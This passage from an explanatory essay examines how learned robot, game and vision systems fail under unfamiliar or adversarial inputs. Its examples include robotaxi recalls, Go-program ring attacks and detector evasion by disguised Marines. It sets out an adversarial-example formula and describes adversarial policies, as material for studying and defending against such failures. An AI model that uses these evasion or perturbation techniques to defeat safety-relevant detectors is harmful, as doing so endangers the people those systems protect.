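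Looking more often helped controllers little, so these failures don't seem to come mainly from action chunking, which keeps a controller from reacting in the middle of a chunk. Averaged over five types of mid-task change, controllers succeeded 21.6% of the time when they carried out each whole chunk before looking again, 24.1% when they carried out half and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

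A controller can also fail when something hides what it needs to see. In one group of tasks, an object blocked the main camera's view of the target throughout. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 55% of the time with an additional camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without that camera never succeeded. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle without changing the simulated scene. Its successes fell from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts across five tasks. They note that an attempt can begin with reasonable movements and become unrecoverable before any action looks obviously wrong. For this reason they work on monitors that predict failure, as does Agia (2026) in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

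Simulation makes these comparisons possible. Researchers can start two runs from exactly the same state, change one thing and repeat the test hundreds of times without breaking anything. They can also check that the changed task is still feasible, as LIBERO-Pro2.0 did by reviewing nearly 20,000 recorded runs. Its tests of combined changes are harder to interpret. All five controllers succeeded at least 69% of the time with either a tighter opening or a new object colour alone, but only about 9% to 13% of the time with both. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so each controller may have solved one and failed the other seven, perhaps because the combination had made those seven nearly impossible.

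A simulated success rate also doesn't predict how often a real robot would fail, because that depends on how often each change occurs in a real kitchen or warehouse. The benchmark was designed to cover many types of problem, not to match how often they occur. It didn't vary weight, friction or stiffness, and it represented a lost grip by placing the object where it might have landed instead of simulating the fall. Real arms share some of the weaknesses, as the experiment with swapped camera positions showed, but the exact percentages apply only to eight tabletop tasks in one simulator.

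### The last twenty metres before the tarp

In LIBERO-Pro2.0, briefly hiding the target in the middle of a task lowered the five controllers' scores by at most six points, because the object was still on the table when the view cleared. A car approaching a person can't rely on this, because it may reach the person before the view clears.

Suppose the car is driving at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second, and the tarp comes into view 20 metres ahead. The car needs about 9 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. If it chooses an action ten times a second and classifies the tarp as debris in the first ten frames, it travels 11 metres before braking and can only just stop in time. If it makes the same mistake in the first 15 frames and then recognises the person in every later frame, it still hits them at about 32 km/h. It may also be unable to swerve in time, for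 example if it has already moved over to pass the "debris" between its wheels.

The same 15 wrong frames would be harmless if they began 60 metres away, because the car would still have more than 40 metres left. A frame-by-frame test gives the same error rate in both cases, but the quantity Ross and colleagues call u is close to zero at 60 metres and includes the whole collision at 9 metres.

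## People who act in ways nobody planned for

So far, the person under the tarp has been a matter of chance, present in the yard with some probability whatever the robot can or can't recognise. But people can also choose what to do because a machine is watching. There are three cases to keep apart:

- Someone lies under the tarp to keep off the rain and isn't thinking about the robot at all.
- Someone suspects that a machine is looking for people and improvises a disguise without knowing how the machine works.
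- Someone can run a copy of the robot's model and computes an input that makes it fail.

The same detector can have a very different miss rate in each case. Suppose there are ten ways to cross the yard, and the detector misses 1% of people who use any of the first nine and 90% of people who use the tenth. If only 1 in 10,000 ordinary visitors uses the tenth, the average miss rate for ordinary visitors is still about 1%.

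An intruder who picks one of the ten ways at random gets past 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9% of the time, while one who knows about the tenth gets past 90% of the time. If engineers cut the miss rate for the first nine ways to 0.1%, the average also falls to about 0.1%, but the intruder who knows about the tenth still gets past 90% of the time.

When a person chooses the input, the relevant measure is the worst case, meaning the highest miss rate among the inputs that person can produce. This excludes failures that require altering single pixels in the camera's image, because a trespasser can carry a tarp but can't alter those pixels.

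### Eight Marines and a robot

The Marine who disguised himself as a fir tree was one of eight in a test run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The test was part of Squad X, a programme meant to give infantry squads a better picture of their surroundings, including anyone approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight got close enough to touch it.

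Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, and two others hid under a cardboard box. The somersaulting pair is the more interesting case because nothing covered them. If they were in plain view, the sensor had plenty of evidence, and the system probably failed because it had learned only what walking people look like. The box did hide evidence, though most human guards would be suspicious of a box moving across open ground.

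The story is weak evidence because it rests on what one official, Phil Root of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, recalled to Scharre, and there seem to be no published data on the detector. It's unclear how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it without a disguise on the seventh day, so we can't tell how much the disguises helped. Eight successes in eight attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 69% even if the attempts were independent, and those of the Marines who worked in pairs weren't. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't represent what AI could do in 2023.

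The Marines fall into the middle category. They knew that the system was meant to detect people and had watched their own squad train it, but they had no access to its network.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

By July 2026, some Russian military trucks in Ukraine had bold black and white stripes. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an Economist article, explains that the stripes are meant to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones, since they do little to hide a truck from a human. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says in Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to be in the training data, so a model may not recognise one.

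It is unclear whether the stripes work. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy is confident that patterns missing from a drone's training data would affect its detector, but this is expert opinion. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often the drones' software detects striped and plain trucks under similar conditions, and neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

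There are also reasons to expect the stripes to have little effect. Analysts cited in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* object that many drones also carry thermal cameras, which paint may hardly affect, and that the stripes could make trucks easier for human operators to spot. Humans still fly most combat drones, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. At most, then, the stripes might stop the software from pointing out a truck that an operator could still find.

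Any advantage from the stripes is probably temporary. Humphreys expects that Ukraine will need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a classifier, and Russia could then change the pattern. At least one truck has already appeared with swirls instead.

Engineers can't simply make such a detector accept a wider range of objects. De Cubber points out that if they train it on military buses, they don't want it to count school buses as the same thing. A patrol robot that reports every moving lump wastes a guard's time, but a weapon that treats unfamiliar vehicles as targets could kill civilians.

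### Inputs computed to cause mistakes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, take this definition from Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher. The best-known method reverses the logic of training. Instead of changing the weights to lower the loss, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it:

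x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss and θ the weights. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Every pixel then changes by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In a 2015 example shown in slides by Gleave and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

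Tiny changes to many pixels can have such a large effect because they all shift the network's score in the same direction. If each pixel's change shifts the score by 0.001 and the effects add up, 10,000 pixels shift it by 10. With random changes of the same size, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.1. A network can therefore cope well with random disturbances and still fail against a calculated one.

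Some attacks also work on physical objects. Infobae describes a plastic turtle from 2017 whose shell pattern made a computer classify it as a rifle, and stickers on a road that made a Tesla's driving software steer towards the oncoming lane.

### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues asked whether an opponent could produce the same kind of failure just by moving its body. They used simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play, in which each controller practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's controller fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the original training.

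The new blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The researchers then repeated the games with a "blind" runner, whose input always placed the blocker at a typical starting position instead of its real one.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | New blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

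Against a normal blocker, seeing helps the runner. Against the new one, it is almost the whole problem.

Strange behaviour alone usually failed to beat these controllers, however. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay completely limp each won less than 1% of games. The same was true in a sumo game, although such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Random movements also produced activity inside the victims' networks that was nearly as unusual as what the trained adversaries produced. Most of these controllers could therefore handle unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimised against them. This is somewhat reassuring about a person who is under the tarp by chance, but not about someone who has studied the robot.

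The attack was less effective when fewer numbers described the adversary's joint positions. In the humanoid sumo game, which has 24 such numbers, a kneeling adversary made one victim fall over in 88% of games, but it did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two victims. With four-legged robots, which have 15, adversaries won far less often.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Those simulated runners were not very capable, and stronger controllers might be harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits"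 per move measures how much it searches.

The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves. Their first adversary tricked KataGo's network, playing without search, into ending the game early while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the trick, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

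The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of games to this adversary. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

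Yet amateurs beat this adversary easily. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A ranking by average strength can't represent such a circle. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (September 2026) found the same problem on a smaller scale in programs that play a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other had results 28 percentage points apart when each faced a learner trained specifically to beat it, though the researchers did only one such training run per program.

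KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the Go research. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network is trained on few of them. They also vary enormously, for example in size and in what lies inside them. What the network learns about ordinary groups of stones doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary that finds one weak variety has no reason to look for others.

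### Training against the attack

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training data. In its ideal form, engineers choose the weights θ that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ: max over a in A of loss(θ, a)

A is the set of actions the attacker can take. Engineers can't compute the maximum over A for a game like Go, so they substitute the strongest attacks they have found. The resulting controller may be safe only against those attacks.

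Training the runner further against the prone blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 86% to about 10%. But a newly trained blocker beat the improved runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. This was still some progress, because the new blocker had to trip the runner physically and could no longer win just by disrupting its behaviour. However, a runner trained only against the prone blocker lost its ability to play against normal blockers, and one trained against both still lost to normal blockers more often than before.

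KataGo's developers began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat the adversary, and continued alternating for nine rounds. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so for the second defence they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each program.

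| Program | Attack | Adversary wins | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring positions in training | Ring | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | New ring variant | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring variant | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring variant | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
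| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final round's ring attack | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. More search usually helped, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. But none of the programs withstood every new adversary, and the new rings are hardly more difficult for a human than the old ones. In the "gift" attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when that rule does. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games,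 so a network that ignores it loses very little in training.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks takes much more, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. They conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find ways to produce varied attacks with less computation.

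Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Mixing convolutional and transformer layers in one network lowered the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested the mixed network on 24 games from the original attack and did not train a new adversary against it.

Another idea is to train controllers against a varied population of opponents instead of through ordinary self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. The controllers were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but an opponent trained against each of them still learned to win more than half its games.

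The attacker used in training can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robot movement, warns that when the attacker's reward is just the robot's loss, its attacks may stop improving, leaving the robot robust only to weak attacks. The study instead rewards its attacker for making the robot fail in unsafe ways.

### How practical are such attacks?

A common reply is that attacks like these are hard to carry out in the field. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, and training the ring adversary took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics processor. Few trespassers could do anything similar with a patrol robot. The automated attack was much weaker without access to its opponent's network. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

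A 6.1% chance of winning each game can be enough for someone who can keep trying. Over 50 independent games, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.939⁵⁰, or about 96%. In the yard, however, the first failed attempt may bring a guard. The reply is therefore much stronger for a system that people watch than for one that anybody can test repeatedly in private.

The reply is weaker when people can understand the idea behind the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. The expert won over 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several more programs. An attacker could likewise develop a method on a freely available model and try it on a closed one.

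The Marines showed with their cardboard box that improvised disguises don't need access or computation. Their test is therefore the most direct challenge to the reply, but it is also the least well documented of these results.

A car's controller can be exploitable without being faulty. Gleave and colleagues limited their study to games with a winner and a loser because, in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible controller may be exploitable. A car that stops for every tarp lets anyone with a tarp hold up traffic, but its makers may still prefer it to a car that drives over tarps.

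## Rare situations met by robotaxis and security cameras in service

Most odd situations that a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) encounters come from weather, roadworks or other traffic, not from anyone trying to fool it. Each kind may be very rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet encounters some of them every day. Engineers call these many rare situations the long tail.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles, independently of the others. A car then meets an odd situation of some kind about every 1,000 miles. The chance that a particular kind has still not come up after m miles is

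e^(−m / 10,000,000)

After 10 million miles this is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so nearly 3,700 kinds are still unseen. Between them they occur about 3,700 times in the next 10 million miles, which means that a new kind turns up roughly every 2,700 miles. More driving gives these figures:

| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3,679 | 2,700 miles |
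| 20 million | 1,353 | 7,400 miles |
| 50 million | 67 | 148,000 miles |
| 100 million | Fewer than 1 | 22 million miles |

Real situations probably vary widely in frequency, so a fleet can keep meeting new kinds long after it has met nearly all the more common ones. Suppose there are another 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, 50 million of them since the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). After that distance, the fleet would still not have met about 76% of these rarer kinds. It would meet a new one about every 131,000 miles, or about four times a day.

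These counts are invented, and they depend on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. A controller may also handle a new kind of situation correctly, as when a car steers round the first sofa it meets in the road. But a network may learn very little from meeting a situation once.

### Operating domains

An operating domain, which the industry usually calls an "operational design domain" (ODD), is the set of roads, weather, places or tasks for which a system's maker or regulator approves it. The domain is a list of permitted conditions, whereas the training distribution is a set of probabilities, and the two need not match. A company can approve its cars for all the city streets in Austin, Texas, even if its training data include few scenes of police officers directing traffic there. In May 2026, a Waymo car collided with another car in such a scene. The company's crash report, reproduced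 in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists "Yes" under "Within ODD".

After a failure, a company can improve the controller or limit the conditions in which it operates. Limiting the conditions changes the deployment distribution but not the controller. Withdrawing the freight-yard robot on rainy nights, when people are most likely to use tarps, would lower its overall miss rate, but the robot would still miss 70% of the covered people it met.

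This works only for conditions that someone can check in advance, such as heavy rain in a forecast or freeways on a map. Maps don't show which tarps have people under them. This approach also doesn't determine what a car should do once it is in a situation it doesn't recognise.

### Hazards that the cars detected

A US vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must issue a formal recall, even if it has already replaced the faulty software, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. The maker files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These reports often describe what a car detected and what it then did, but the company writes the description itself.

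On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is enough for a puddle, but a car needs to stop if the water is too deep to cross. Because the perception model had detected the hazard, the fault lay at least partly in the choice of action. Waymo doesn't give the car's estimate of the depth, so it's unclear whether a more accurate estimate would have made the car stop.

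The cars also detected the hazard in a much more common situation, when a school bus had stopped. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past while the lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. An existing feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it forward to clear the way.

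The buses were the same as before, but another part of the software had in effect changed the older feature's input distribution by sending it predictions unlike those it had received before.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for driving around stopped school buses, and it installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The Austin school district had asked the company to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, which would have narrowed its operating domain. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin.

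In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and almost a year had passed since. Even if the fix had cut the incident rate to a fifth, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, although schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo found.

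A system can also detect a person but fail to classify them consistently. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

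At about 70 km/h, the car travelled nearly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, four times the distance it needed to stop under hard braking. The software also waited one second after detecting an emergency before it responded, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. The NTSB nevertheless named a human failure as the probable cause, because the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone.

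Investigators needed 20 months and access to the car's internal records to establish all this. Much less is public about a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB is still working out the probable cause.

### Hazards that the cars missed or lost from view

Some failures seem to begin with perception. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers that the software failed to detect, NBC Washington reported. Nobody was hurt, and new software reached all the affected cars by the end of 2024.

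On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into heavy smoke and entered a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke can hide firefighters and fire engines as a tarp hides a person, but the smoke itself is visible and is a reason to stop, so better training could help.

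Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but that may only reflect the size of its fleet, since the recall covered 105 vehicles. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter to the industry from NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Zoox and Morrison can both be right, because emergency scenes are common but few are unmarked fire scenes behind thick smoke.

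Waymo's recall 26E087 followed a crash in Austin on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled to it, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the fullest account of the recall, and Reuters gives the same outline in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

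The crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut is probably about the same event, though it doesn't give the day. It says the Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) and slowed to yield, and the other car, which an officer had waved through, struck its front right side. Nobody reported an injury. A controller that used only its current images would make this mistake, because the last images didn't show an order to wait. There is no public information on whether Waymo's software worked that way, but its sensors had certainly recorded enough information to avoid the mistake a few seconds earlier.

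The causes are harder to separate on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May events the software failed to recognise the roadworks "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. So we can't tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure but entered it to avoid another hazard.

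The dates show a weakness in the long-tail calculation, which treats every encounter with an odd situation as independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers would probably differ more. A citywide event, though very rare per mile, can affect an even larger part of a fleet at once. During a major power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

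### New software or a smaller operating domain

The companies used both remedies, often one after the other:

| Recall | Vehicles | Narrower operating domain | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | None | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | Faster roads, at times and places with a raised risk of flooding | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway roadworks (26E035) | 3,871 | No unrestricted freeway driving until late June 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
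| Heavy smoke, Zoox (26E044) | 105 | Stronger measures to keep cars away from active fires | 15 July 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | No freeway trips | Still in development in late November 2026 |
| Officers directing traffic (26E087) | 4,488 | None reported | Mid-September to early November 2026 |

Restricting where and when robotaxis drive is quicker than updating their software. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the flood. New software for freeways took about four weeks after the May incidents, and the update for police signals reached the last cars six months after the crash. A restriction would have been hard to design for police signals, because an officer can step into any junction at any time.

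Waymo's return to the freeways shows how hard it is to know when to lift a restriction. The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in them. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None of them caused a collision or an injury.

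Another Waymo robotaxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on 6 November while officers were slowing traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road. The officers had to block it with their cars, Police1 reported. California then barred Waymo from its freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

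It is unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in the spring. The June software may have handled only the kinds of closure that engineers had already seen, or it may have handled most closures and failed in a small share of a large number. Waymo attributes the later incidents to unusual circumstances, which fits either explanation.

### Gun-detection cameras in schools

Some schools use software that searches their security camera images for guns. When it finds a likely match, a person reviews the image and decides whether to raise the alarm. Real guns are so rare in any one school that almost all the objects the software examines are harmless, and some of those look a little like guns.

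On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a student who had been holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know they had cancelled it and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for people to check. On this view, the perception error was acceptable, and the harm came from what people did with the alert.

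Human review didn't prevent a false alarm in Oviedo, Florida, in December 2025. Software from the company ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes defended the alert, saying the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

A detector can also miss a real gun, which is much more serious. In January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras and did not detect the gun. The company said the gun was not visible to the cameras because of where the shooter was. If that's right, detecting it would have required cameras in other places rather than a better-trained detector.

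An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, and neither company appears to have published one measured by outsiders in working schools. Even a very low rate of false alarms per image could make nearly all alerts false. Suppose a school has 100 cameras and the software checks one image per second from each, eight hours a day, 180 days a year, or about 518 million images a year. If only one harmless image in 10 million triggers an alert, the school still gets about 52 false alerts a year. If a real gun comes into view once in 1,000 years of operation at an average school, there are about 52,000 false alerts for every true one.

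Engineers can reduce the false alerts by requiring a closer match, but then the software will miss more real guns. It is hard to measure how many it misses because so few cases occur, and staged tests with actors carrying replica guns may not resemble real cases. False alarms bring police and reporters, but misses tend to go unrecorded because a gun that stays in its owner's bag afterward is never counted.

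### Robotaxi crash rates and human crash rates

Recall reports list failures but not the number of similar situations that went well. The 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November would mean a failure rate of 1 in 100 if Waymo's cars had encountered 1,100 closures, but 1 in 10,000 if they had encountered 110,000. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, who sometimes enter closed lanes too.

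Crashes are easier to compare, because crash counts and mileages exist for both robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo itself published the newest comparison in September 2026, covering the 271 million miles its cars had driven in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. Clubic reports that the cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

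Waymo also reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,026 for human drivers. For the serious crashes, the implied totals are about 3 and 58. Chance can strongly affect a count as small as three, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo starts from police reports and adds a correction of 32% for unreported injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be roughly 75%, instead of 82%. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver has an older car with fewer sensors, and that some of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when comparing the software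 with a person driving an equally well-equipped car, but it matters less for pedestrians, who share the road with the cars people actually drive.

An independent study of a smaller, older data set supports the general result. The insurers' institute IIHS, which ran the braking tests with reflective clothing, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably report to the police. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to filter the reports, and they judged that only 22% of 736 reports on automated vehicles met this standard.

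The IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless cars had an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The difference for all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that the sample there was small. The average therefore doesn't guarantee the same advantage in every city, and the study doesn't cover other companies, which don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

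These comparisons also don't show how well the cars handle rare situations. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that combined safety figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents. Including them would not have changed the result because no one crashed, and the same is true of the school-bus incidents in the 2025 recall. A car can have far fewer crashes than a human driver and still be worse at obeying a police officer or staying out of roadworks.

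If a robotaxi meets a person under a tarp once in a billion miles on average, there is a 76% chance that Waymo's 271 million miles included no such encounter. Without an encounter, the crash rate would be the same whether the cars would have stopped for such a person or driven on.

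## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

A self-driving car with no examples of a person under a tarp in its training data might still avoid hitting one if its software could detect that the scene was unfamiliar. The easiest warning sign to use would be low confidence, because a classifier already computes a confidence score, but that score can be close to 100% for an image unlike anything in the training data.

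### Why high confidence means little

A classifier first computes a score for each of its K labels. The softmax function then turns the scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

With two labels, the softmax formula gives the first label a probability of 88% if the scores are 2 and 0, and 99.995% if they are 10 and 0. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, not the number of similar images in the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence was 91%.

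For networks built from ReLU units, confidence can even increase with distance from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this by following an input x as a growing number α multiplies it:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.
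2. As α grows, the input αx moves along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so the input must eventually reach a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The score with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others.
4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

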